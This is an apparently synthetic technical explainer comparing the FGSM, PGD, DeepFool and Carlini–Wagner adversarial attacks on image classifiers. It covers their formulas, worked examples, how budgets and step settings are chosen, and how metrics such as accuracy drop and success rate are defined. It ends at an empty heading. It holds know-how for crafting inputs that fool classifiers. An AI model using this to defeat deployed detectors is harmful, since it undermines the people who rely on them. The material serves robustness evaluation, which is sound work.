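# Comparing FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks: how consistently they degrade simple and complex classifiers

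## Evasion attacks, model complexity and the meaning of consistency

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack are standard algorithms that slightly alter an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it. It is an open question whether some of them harm simple and complex models more evenly than others. Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, ran all four against five image classifiers and found DeepFool the most consistent and Carlini–Wagner the least.

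In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a trained model, not the model's weights. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early instances of evasion to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. The modern form dates from 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find harmful changes to the inputs of neural networks.

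### One altered picture

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a typical example. Adding a faint pattern to a photograph changes a network's label from "whale" to "turtle", although a person would still see a whale. FGSM produces the same wrong label for the same photograph but needs a larger change.

An attacker looking for such a pattern treats the picture as a list x of numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), with one number per pixel, or three per pixel in colour. A classifier turns this list into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the label is always the class with the highest logit.

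The loss measures how badly the model has done on an input. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. During training, a developer computes how the loss responds to each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss responds to each pixel instead. The result is the input gradient, which has one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Brightening the pixels with positive entries and darkening those with negative ones lowers the probability of the correct class, "whale", at least for small enough changes.

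The change added to the input is the perturbation, δ, and its size depends on the ruler. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual options, of which two matter most here:

- L∞ size is the largest change to any one input value, max |δᵢ|.
- L2 size is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change, √(Σ δᵢ²).

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. For example, a greyscale 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8, while flipping a single pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 under both norms. The single-pixel change is therefore ten times as large as the uniform shift under L∞, but only just over a third as large under L2.

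An attack's budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation it may use, and it can be interpreted only if the norm and pixel scale are known. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used an L∞ budget of .007 to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network, gave to a photograph. On that network's scale, this is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. For handwritten digits they used .25, a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read the digits after a change of that size because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. The same ε may therefore be large for one dataset and negligible for another.

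All four attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Real attackers seldom have this access. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 webpage samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. The case for white-box attacks is that they test a model against a worst-case opponent.

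### Steps, objective and target are separate properties

An attack can be iterative, minimal-perturbation and targeted at once, although descriptions often present these labels as separate categories. "Single-step" and "iterative" describe whether the algorithm updates the input once or repeatedly, while "minimal-perturbation" describes its objective. "Targeted" means that the attacker wants the classifier to output one chosen wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label.

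| Attack | Steps | Objective | Size measure | Chosen target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One | Most damage within a budget | L∞ | Optional |
| PGD | Many | Most damage within a budget | L∞ or L2 | Optional |
| DeepFool | Many | Smallest change that works | L2, adaptable to others | No |
| Carlini–Wagner | Many | Smallest change that works | L2, L∞ or number of pixels changed | Optional |

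The objective is the division that matters most for comparing results. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, start from the observation that an attacker has two aims in tension, a confident misclassification and a small perturbation. A fixed-budget attack caps the size and pushes for the most damage:

maximise loss(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A minimum-norm attack insists on the wrong label and economises on size:

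minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x).

FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats them as one-step and many-step attempts at the same maximisation. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are minimum-norm attacks. Both types must keep the altered pixels between 0 and 1. PGD is iterative like DeepFool, but it shares FGSM's objective, which determines how to interpret its results. The taxonomy in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also separates the attacker's knowledge, objective and choice of target, but it calls fixed-budget attacks "minimum-confidence" attacks, which typically use all of ε to lower the model's confidence in the true label.

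Carlini–Wagner causes the most confusion. Its inventors presented it as a targeted attack and tested it only that way. They also noted that it can work without a target by running once for every wrong label and keeping the closest result, which takes nine runs on a ten-class problem. Software usually avoids the repeated runs by changing the objective so that any wrong label will do. Zarras et al. attribute some of the attack's effects to its "targeted nature", although their description of the algorithm allows both forms. Reaching one particular wrong label can never take a smaller change than reaching the nearest wrong label, so a comparison of targeted Carlini–Wagner with untargeted DeepFool would reflect the difference in goals as much as the difference in algorithms.

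### What "simple" and "complex" can mean

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called units, from the list before it. artint.info's *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a textbook chapter, defines depth as the number of layers, counting the output layer but not the input, and width as the number of units in the widest layer. Parameter count is the number of weights that training adjusts, including the constant terms. People use "complex" for all of these, though one can increase without the others.

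The textbook chapter's digit classifier has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 512 units and 10 outputs, which gives it a depth of two and 407,050 parameters. The fully connected network that Zarras et al. tested on digits has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. It is deeper, at three layers, but has only 109,386 parameters, a little over a quarter as many. The textbook's network is therefore the simpler of the two by depth but the more complex by width or parameter count.

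Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, weaken the connection further because a convolutional layer reuses one small set of weights across the whole picture. LeNet, an early design that Zarras et al. also tested, has five layers with weights and, with the usual 5 × 5 filters, about 62,000 parameters, fewer than either of the shallower networks above. VGG11, at the other end of their range, has eleven such layers, and the PyTorch library lists 132,863,336 parameters for its standard version. Because LeNet and VGG11 differ in depth, width and parameter count, comparing them cannot show which of these made the difference.

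"Shallow" is used even more loosely. Goodfellow and colleagues apply it to a softmax classifier with no hidden layer, which is a linear model. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) use it in the standard textbook sense, for a network with a single hidden layer. Zarras et al. use it for small convolutional networks, including LeNet. Input size can also affect which models count as complex. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes even shallow digit networks as "complex enough to be vulnerable" because of their large number of input values. When two studies disagree about whether shallow models resist attack better, it helps to check first whether they tested the same kind of model.

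Training also matters, independently of architecture. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels, so that it learns to resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit network's error rate on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. They had also widened the network's layers from 240 units to 1,600, so this early result combines the effects of training and size.

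### Three measures of harm

Accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, in percentage points. (Zarras et al. subtract the other way round, so their drops are negative.) It is easy to read, but it cannot exceed the model's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, guessing would score about 10%, and one of their networks, MobileNetV2, classified only 18% of clean images correctly. No attack could therefore lower its accuracy by more than 18 points.

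Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose label the attack changes as intended, but studies use different denominators. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack reduces that to 20, a drop of 60 points. If the researcher attacks only the 80 correctly classified images, the success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues divide by the whole dataset and count already misclassified images as successes with a perturbation of size zero, which makes the rate 80%. By that convention, the weak MobileNetV2 would have an 82% success rate before any attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network-intrusion detectors, divides by the number of adversarial examples the attack crafted.

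The smallest successful perturbation is the shortest change to a given input that alters the label a given model assigns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call its length the robustness of the classifier at that point. Researchers usually cannot compute this length exactly for a deep network. If an attack succeeds with a change of size 0.5, the true minimum is at most 0.5. A failed attack does not establish a lower limit, because a better search might have succeeded. Studies then report the mean or median size over many inputs.

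An attack's success rate at budget ε is the share of inputs for which it found a successful perturbation no larger than ε, and its median perturbation size is the budget at which that share reaches half. A success rate at one budget is thus a single point on a curve. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that an attack can do well at one value of ε and poorly at another. They add that the area under a curve of accuracy against budget does not fairly compare models with different clean accuracies. To address this, they propose an optimality score, which measures how close an attack's perturbations come to the smallest that any tested attack found.

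The accuracy drop also means something different for each family of attack. Under FGSM or PGD, it reflects how much accuracy a model loses when changes to the input are kept within a stated limit. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner have no such limit in their basic form, so a search that works properly will reduce almost any undefended model's accuracy to near zero. If accuracy stays high, the search most likely stopped early or went wrong, and a tiny change to the input may still be enough to fool the model.

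### Strong attacks and even attacks

Consistency here means how little an attack's effect varies from model to model on a stated measure. It is separate from strength, as some invented figures show.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack A | Drop from A | Accuracy under attack B | Drop from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 95% | 5% | 90 points | 75% | 20 points |
| Medium | 90% | 45% | 45 points | 68% | 22 points |
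| Large | 40% | 0% | 40 points | 22% | 18 points |

Attack A harms every model more than attack B does, with an average drop of about 58 points compared with 20. Its effect also varies far more between models, with drops that span 50 points compared with 4 for B. A is still the better choice for breaking a particular model, because B's consistency does not make up for its weakness.

A model's accuracy cannot drop by more than its clean accuracy. Attack A reduces the large model's accuracy to zero and only halves the medium model's, yet the medium model records the bigger drop. An attack that reduced all three models to zero would produce drops of 95, 90 and 40 points, a spread of 55. By this measure it would be less consistent than A, even though it had the same effect on every model. Dividing each drop by clean accuracy gives 100% for all three models, which is perfect consistency.

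Zarras et al. say DeepFool caused the "most consistent and severe" drops, but this combines consistency with severity, and they give no measure of spread to support "consistent". They ran each attack five times on each model and averaged the results, but repetition tests whether an attack produces the same result each time on one model. An attack can do that and still severely degrade one classifier while having little effect on another.

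## FGSM and PGD: the most damage within a fixed limit

FGSM and PGD search the same box of allowed perturbations. FGSM computes the gradient once and takes a single full-sized step, while PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. The extra steps do no more damage to a two-class linear model, but on some networks FGSM causes only a moderate loss of accuracy while PGD causes total failure.

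### FGSM takes one full-sized step

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by treating the loss near a clean image x as a linear function. If g is the input gradient at x, then for a small perturbation δ

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker cannot change loss(x), so the task is to make the sum as large as possible. Each pixel contributes its own term, gᵢδᵢ, and the L∞ budget lets each δᵢ range between −ε and +ε whatever the other pixels do. The best choice is therefore +ε wherever the gradient is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. This gives FGSM's formula:

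x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)),

where y is the correct label and "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero). Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania describe the same step as the steepest one available under an L∞ limit. The attacker then clips any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1.

Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The step uses only the gradient's signs, so a pixel with a large influence on the loss changes by the same amount as one with almost none. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and steps in the direction that lowers it. Both versions need only one gradient computation per image.

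### On a two-class linear model, one step is enough

A linear model with 784 inputs multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and it classifies the image correctly if the score is positive. If the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.02, their absolute values add up to 784 × 0.02 = 15.68. At ε = 0.1, FGSM shifts every pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the score, so the score falls by 0.1 × 15.68 ≈ 1.57. An image that started with a score of 1.2 ends at −0.37 and is misclassified.

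Random changes of the same size do far less damage because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.02, randomly shifting each pixel up or down by 0.1 typically moves the score by about 0.06. The damage from FGSM grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same, and Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why very simple models are vulnerable.

No multi-step attack can improve on the 1.57. In a model of this kind, the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so one step already moves every pixel to its limit in the most damaging direction. Clipping reduces the figure for images with black or white pixels, but equally for every attack.

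Logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability for two classes, fits this description exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) compares FGSM directly with PGD on models that predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. On logistic regression, both attacks gave the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) to two decimal places at all three budgets, down to 64.12% at the largest. At that budget, a network with one hidden layer of 64 units scored 62.77% under FGSM and 62.75% under PGD. But the attacks could alter only six of the 102 inputs, so the results may not be this close on images.

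With more than two classes, the guarantee does not hold even for a linear model. The gradient of the loss combines the weights of all the classes in proportions that depend on the current probabilities, so some of its components can change sign as the image changes.

### PGD recomputes the gradient as it moves

In its L∞ form, PGD works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation, with each δᵢ between −ε and +ε.
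2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image, x + δ.
3. Move each pixel by a small step size, α, in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the box by resetting any δᵢ beyond ±ε to the nearest limit, and clip the pixels to between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Leaving aside the clipping of pixels, each update is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ loss(x + δ, y)), −ε, +ε).

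The attacker can also restart from several random points and keep the most damaging result for each image. In the L2 version, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks δ whenever its length exceeds ε. Although the name includes "descent", the attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended FGSM into the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. This method begins at the clean image, so every run follows the same path. A random start lets repeated runs explore different parts of the box, which matters because the loss can have many separate peaks there. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart, but the loss was similar at all of them.

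### When a full step overshoots

A single pixel is enough to show how FGSM can fail where smaller steps succeed. Suppose that changing the pixel by δ gives the following gap between the wrong class's logit and the correct class's:

gap(δ) = −0.5 + 10δ − 40δ².

The model gives the wrong label whenever the gap is positive. The loss rises and falls with the gap, so their slopes have the same sign.

| Change to the pixel | Gap | Slope of the gap | Label |
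|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | +10 | Correct |
| 0.05 | −0.1 | +6 | Correct |
| 0.10 | +0.1 | +2 | Wrong |
| 0.15 | +0.1 | −2 | Wrong |
| 0.30 | −1.1 | −14 | Correct |

The slope at the clean image is positive, so FGSM with a budget of 0.3 moves straight to 0.30. This overshoots the region of wrong labels, which runs from about 0.07 to 0.18, and leaves the model more confident in the correct class than it was on the clean image. The basic iterative method, with steps of 0.05, reaches that region on its second step.

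FGSM would have succeeded with a smaller budget. At ε = 0.1 it reaches 0.10, where the classifier assigns the wrong label. Raising ε to 0.3 gives the attacker more options without removing any, but FGSM then fails because it always uses the full budget.

After its second step, the iterative attack alternates between 0.10 and 0.15 and never settles on the peak at 0.125. A fixed step size can keep PGD below the maximum in this way, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses such cycles to save computation. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) tested a variant of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, on models that included those of Mądry and colleagues. The 1,000-step runs tended to level off below the best attainable loss at all seven step sizes,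 while Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs, reached a higher loss every time. The 2025 paper found that Auto-PGD often does no better than the fixed-step version, and sometimes worse, so the advantage may depend on the models. Either way, the similar peaks that Mądry and colleagues found show that the starting point matters little, but not that PGD has found the maximum.

In a real image, the best direction can change along the way as well as the best distance. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, followed PGD step by step on small convolutional networks that classify pictures of clothing. One measurement was the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Early in the attack it averaged 0.76 on a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 but only 0.20 on one trained at ε = 0.2. On the second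 network, then, the gradient at one point was a poor guide to the gradient a single step later. (A later section covers which kinds of model are more curved.)

### How far PGD can actually move

PGD can move a pixel no further from its starting point than the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so a large ε does not help if the steps are too few or too small. For example, *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* used PGD for adversarial training with a nominal limit of 0.3, but took only ten steps of 0.01 from the clean input. As the paper points out, this attack could move an input by at most 0.10.

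With a random start, PGD's steps must be able to cover a greater distance. A pixel that starts at −ε must move 2ε to reach +ε, while one that starts at its clean value must move only ε. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images, started from the clean image and took ten steps of ε/10, just enough to reach the limit. If a pixel's gradient pointed the other way on even one step, the pixel could end at most 0.8ε from its clean value.

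| Attack | Start | Steps × step size | Reach | Needed to reach either limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, digits | Random | 40 × 0.01, with ε = 0.3 | 1.33ε | 2ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Random | 7 × 2, with ε = 8 (of 255) | 1.75ε | 2ε |
| Durgule | Random | 20 × 0.25ε | 5ε | 2ε |
| *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, training | Clean input | 10 × 0.01, with ε = 0.3 | 0.33ε | ε |
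| *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, testing | Random | 10 × 0.2ε | 2ε | 2ε |
| *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* | Clean image | 10 × 0.1ε | ε | ε |

Mądry and colleagues also tested longer attacks. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On their adversarially trained digit network, increasing PGD from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. Reports of PGD results should therefore give the step count, step size and number of restarts alongside ε.

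### What it means if FGSM does more damage

PGD with one step of size ε from the clean image is FGSM. With more steps, PGD searches the same box using more gradient information, so a properly run PGD should do at least about as much damage on average. This is not guaranteed for every image, since a run from a random point can end at a local maximum with lower loss than FGSM reaches. An attacker can guarantee it by running both attacks on each image and keeping the more damaging result.

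If FGSM clearly beats PGD over a whole test set, there is usually a problem with the PGD run. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to suspect an incorrect iterative attack, plot the loss at each step and try a smaller step size if the loss does not move steadily in the intended direction. PGD could also do worse if its steps are too small or too few to cover the allowed distance, or if ε and α are set on different pixel scales. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, say that the iterative attack may be stuck at a local optimum and treat FGSM's advantage as a symptom of gradient masking. None of these explanations would mean that the model withstands the best attack within the budget. The experiment by Zarras et al. on five classifiers includes a case in which FGSM beat PGD, so its settings should be checked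 in the same way.

Very large budgets are a partial exception. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a large image network, on 50,000 photographs. The basic iterative method did more damage than FGSM at budgets below 48 on the 0–255 scale but stopped improving after that, while FGSM drove accuracy almost to zero as ε approached 128. The researchers attribute this to FGSM adding so much noise at these sizes that even people cannot recognise the picture, whereas the iterative method makes finer changes. The iterative method's step count probably contributed too. At ε = 48 their rule gave 52 steps of size 1, so a pixel whose gradient pointed the other way on more than two steps could not finish at its limit. In any case, a budget of half the pixel range lets an attacker turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

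### Shallow and deep models under FGSM in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues' original tests compared simple and complex models. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.25, FGSM gave a softmax classifier with no hidden layer an error rate of 99.9%. The 89.4% error rate mentioned earlier was for a deeper maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The maxout network was more confident in its mistakes, with an average confidence of 97.6% compared with 79.3% for the softmax model. A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but this cannot be compared directly with the digit results because the images, pixel scale and budget differ.

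These results contradicted the idea that adversarial examples were a weakness specific to deep networks. They are weaker evidence that depth helps, because FGSM is close to the best possible attack on a nearly linear model but may be much weaker than the best attack on a maxout network. Some or all of the roughly ten-point gap could therefore reflect the limits of FGSM. In Durgule's tests of a stronger attack, PGD with 20 steps and three random starts per image at ε = 0.1, an ordinary network with 91.61% clean accuracy classified none of 10,000 images correctly.

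A classifier's simplicity did not determine the outcome either. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. Like the softmax classifier, it had no hidden layers, but it was far less linear. Under the same attack, its error rate was 55.4% and its average confidence in its mistakes only 1.2%.

### FGSM and PGD at equal budgets

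*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) compared FGSM and PGD on a small convolutional network that classified handwritten digits with 98.63% accuracy on clean images.

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% | 0.09 points |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | 1.13 points |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | 9.48 points |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | 27.73 points |
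| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | 21.87 points |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% | 1.31 points |

PGD did more damage than FGSM at every budget, but its advantage depended heavily on ε. The attacks were nearly equal at 0.02, where neither lowered accuracy much, and again at 0.30, where both removed almost all of it. Testing only one of those budgets would therefore suggest that PGD's extra steps hardly matter. The random start made little difference. Over five runs at ε = 0.15, accuracy under PGD varied only between 32.36% and 32.54%.

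The results at the larger budgets probably understate what PGD can do. Hummel and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01, so PGD could move a pixel by at most 0.20, while crossing the box takes 0.30 at ε = 0.15 and 0.60 at ε = 0.30. At ε = 0.30, a pixel had to start at an offset of +0.10 or above to reach +0.30, which happens about one time in three. On a linear model with mid-grey pixels, these settings would move the average pixel only 0.17 in the damaging direction, compared with 0.30 for FGSM, so PGD would do less damage. PGD still did more damage than FGSM on this network, which suggests that recomputing the gradient more than made up for the short reach.

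PGD's advantage over FGSM also varies widely between models at the same budget. *SORA* (2026) reports results for both attacks on networks adversarially trained in different ways. At ε = 9/255, a network trained on FGSM examples had 58.07% accuracy under FGSM and 0.04% under PGD, while one trained on PGD examples had 50.86% and 45.94%. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same failure at large budgets and attributed it to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, which a network can learn to handle without becoming robust. The FGSM-trained network was also more accurate under FGSM at ε = 5/255 (91.33%) than at 3/255 (38.17%), although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

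These two networks' accuracies differ by about 7 points under FGSM and about 46 points under PGD. By this measure FGSM is more consistent, but only because it fails to expose the first network's weakness.

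## DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner: the smallest change that works

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner don't cap the size of the change, so a model's resistance to them is measured by how large a change they need. DeepFool finds that change in a few steps, each using a linear approximation to estimate where the label flips. Carlini–Wagner runs a much longer optimisation that depends on a constant, c, and it can fail even on a model that is very easy to fool if the attacker stops before reaching a suitable value of c.

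### DeepFool steps to the nearest estimated boundary

Consider a linear model with two classes and two inputs. Let f be the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's, so the label is correct while f is positive. Suppose that f is 5 on the clean input and its gradient is (3, 4):

f(x + δ) = 5 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂.

The gradient has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so moving one unit directly against it lowers f by 5. The decision boundary, where f = 0, is therefore 5/5 = 1 unit away, and the step that reaches it is

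r = −(f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²) · ∇f(x) = −(5/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8).

No shorter change works. Altering only the second input, for instance, would take a change of 1.25.

A deep network's logits do not follow a straight line, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply the formula repeatedly. With several classes, DeepFool works as follows:

1. Compute every class's logit, and the gradient of each logit, at the current image.
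2. For each wrong class, divide its logit's distance behind the original label's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients. The result estimates how far away that class's boundary is.
3. Step to the nearest estimated boundary.
4. Repeat from the new point until the label changes.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image just over the boundary.

The nearest boundary doesn't always belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose one class trails by 5 with a gradient difference of length 5, and another trails by 2 with a gradient difference of length 1. Their boundaries are an estimated 1 and 2 units away, so DeepFool moves the input toward the first class's boundary, even though that class has the lower logit.

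The single-pixel example used earlier for FGSM shows why the overshoot is necessary. The gap between the wrong logit and the correct one was −0.5 + 10δ − 40δ². DeepFool's first three steps take the pixel to 0.050, 0.067 and 0.0690. The boundary is at 0.0691, and further steps would get closer without crossing it. Multiplying 0.0690 by 1.02 gives 0.0704, which the model mislabels.

For two classes, this procedure is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it usually fooled a network in fewer than three steps, and they also adapted it to other norms. In the two-input example, the L∞ version changes both inputs by −5/7, about −0.71. FGSM would move the inputs in the same directions, but the attacker would have to choose the distance in advance.

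### Reaching the boundary is not the same as finding the shortest route

DeepFool is a greedy algorithm. Each step moves toward the boundary that appears nearest from the current point, and the algorithm never revisits earlier steps to find a shorter route. Suppose the score is 1 − a − ab, where a and b are the changes to two inputs. On the clean image, the gradient is (−1, 0), so b appears to have no effect. DeepFool therefore changes only a and reaches the boundary at (1, 0), a distance of 1. But b affects the score once a increases, and the shortest route ends near (0.72, 0.38), at a distance of 0.82.

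The shortest perturbation meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, unless limits on pixel values prevent it. In this example, DeepFool's perturbation meets the boundary at 45 degrees. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) proves that DeepFool converges to a point on the boundary under certain conditions on the gradients, but the proof does not cover the angle. The paper's variant, SuperDeepFool, adds a projection step that brings the perturbation closer to a right angle with the boundary.

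### Success is part of DeepFool's stopping rule

DeepFool's loop ends when the label changes, so you can learn little about the model from a success rate near 100%. Software also stops the loop after a maximum number of steps. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists this maximum as a setting, and *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) used a limit of 30.

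In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the Foolbox library's version of DeepFool on 1,000 images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and it fooled their network on only 75.4% of them. Carlini and Wagner had reported 100% success with their own version of DeepFool on a network with the same architecture and training settings. The difference is therefore more likely to come from the implementation than from the network. Foolbox's limit of 100 iterations may have been too low, or the software may have had some other fault.

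Rony and colleagues also ran the numbers counting an attack as successful only if its change to the image had an L2 size of 1.5 or less. By that measure, the same digit network kept 81.8% accuracy under DeepFool and 42.1% under Carlini–Wagner.

DeepFool moves an image away from the label the model gives it, even if that label is wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that attacking a misclassified image might therefore correct the mistake. If a researcher attacks the whole test set, a model with low clean accuracy could gain correct answers this way, which would make DeepFool look weaker than it is.

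### Carlini–Wagner weighs size against the logit gap

The condition "the model must give the wrong label" is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty and minimise

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ),

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size. For an untargeted attack, the penalty is

g = max(Z_correct − highest wrong logit, −κ),

where Z stands for a logit. For an attack aimed at a chosen label t, it is

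g = max(highest logit other than Z_t − Z_t, −κ).

With κ = 0, the penalty reaches its minimum as soon as the desired wrong label's score equals the highest score among the other labels. A larger κ makes the optimiser continue until that label leads by κ. In the two-input example, κ = 5 would double the distance from 1 to 2. Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when measuring the smallest change. They raised it to make examples that also fool a second network. When both were ordinary digit networks, the share of examples that fooled the second rose steadily with κ, to nearly 100% at κ = 20.

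They chose this penalty after comparing seven. When they used probabilities instead of logits in the same formula, the attack reached the hardest target label on 18% of digit images, compared with 100% for logits. Logits also remain usable on networks so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

The attack keeps the altered pixels between 0 and 1 by writing each one as

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

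and searching over w, which can be any number, because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. An optimiser called Adam, which adapts its step size for each variable, then adjusts w thousands of times. Since the result lies so close to the boundary, rounding the pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file can undo it. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding.

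### Why the constant c can decide the result

The two-input example has an exact solution if we ignore the limits on pixel values. With κ = 0, the best perturbation is −(c/2) · (3, 4), which gives a score of 5 − 12.5c, until c is large enough for the perturbed input to reach the boundary.

| c | Length of the best perturbation | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 4.875 | Correct |
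| 0.1 | 0.25 | 3.75 | Correct |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.25 | Correct |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | On the boundary |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | On the boundary |

Below c = 0.4, shrinking the perturbation lowers the objective more than changing the label does, so even a perfect optimiser fails. At c = 0.01 the score barely moves, although DeepFool fools the same model in one step. At c = 0.4 and above, the best perturbation ends exactly on the decision boundary. A real optimiser takes finite steps that usually carry it slightly past the boundary, and the software keeps the smallest perturbation that changed the label.

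For a linear score, the threshold is c = 2f/‖∇f‖², which depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing both logits by 100 changes no labels and leaves the boundary 1 unit away, but it reduces the score to 0.05 and the gradient to (0.03, 0.04), which raises the threshold from 0.4 to 40. Carlini–Wagner with c fixed at 1 would succeed on the original model and fail on the rescaled one. DeepFool would take the same step on both, because the factor of 100 cancels out.

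The full attack avoids this problem by searching for c. Suppose it starts at 0.01 and multiplies c by ten after each failure. On the original model, it fails at 0.01 and 0.1, succeeds at 1, and then narrows the range by trying 0.55, 0.325 and so on. On the rescaled model, it first succeeds on the fifth try, at 100. An attacker who allowed only three tries would conclude that the original model was vulnerable and the rescaled one robust.

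Real networks are similarly sensitive. On digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations than necessary. A large c makes the misclassification term outweigh the distance term, so the optimiser can settle on a poor solution. Rony and colleagues ran the full search on MNIST and found that the best c varied between images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained models often needed higher values.

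### A shortened search can create differences between models

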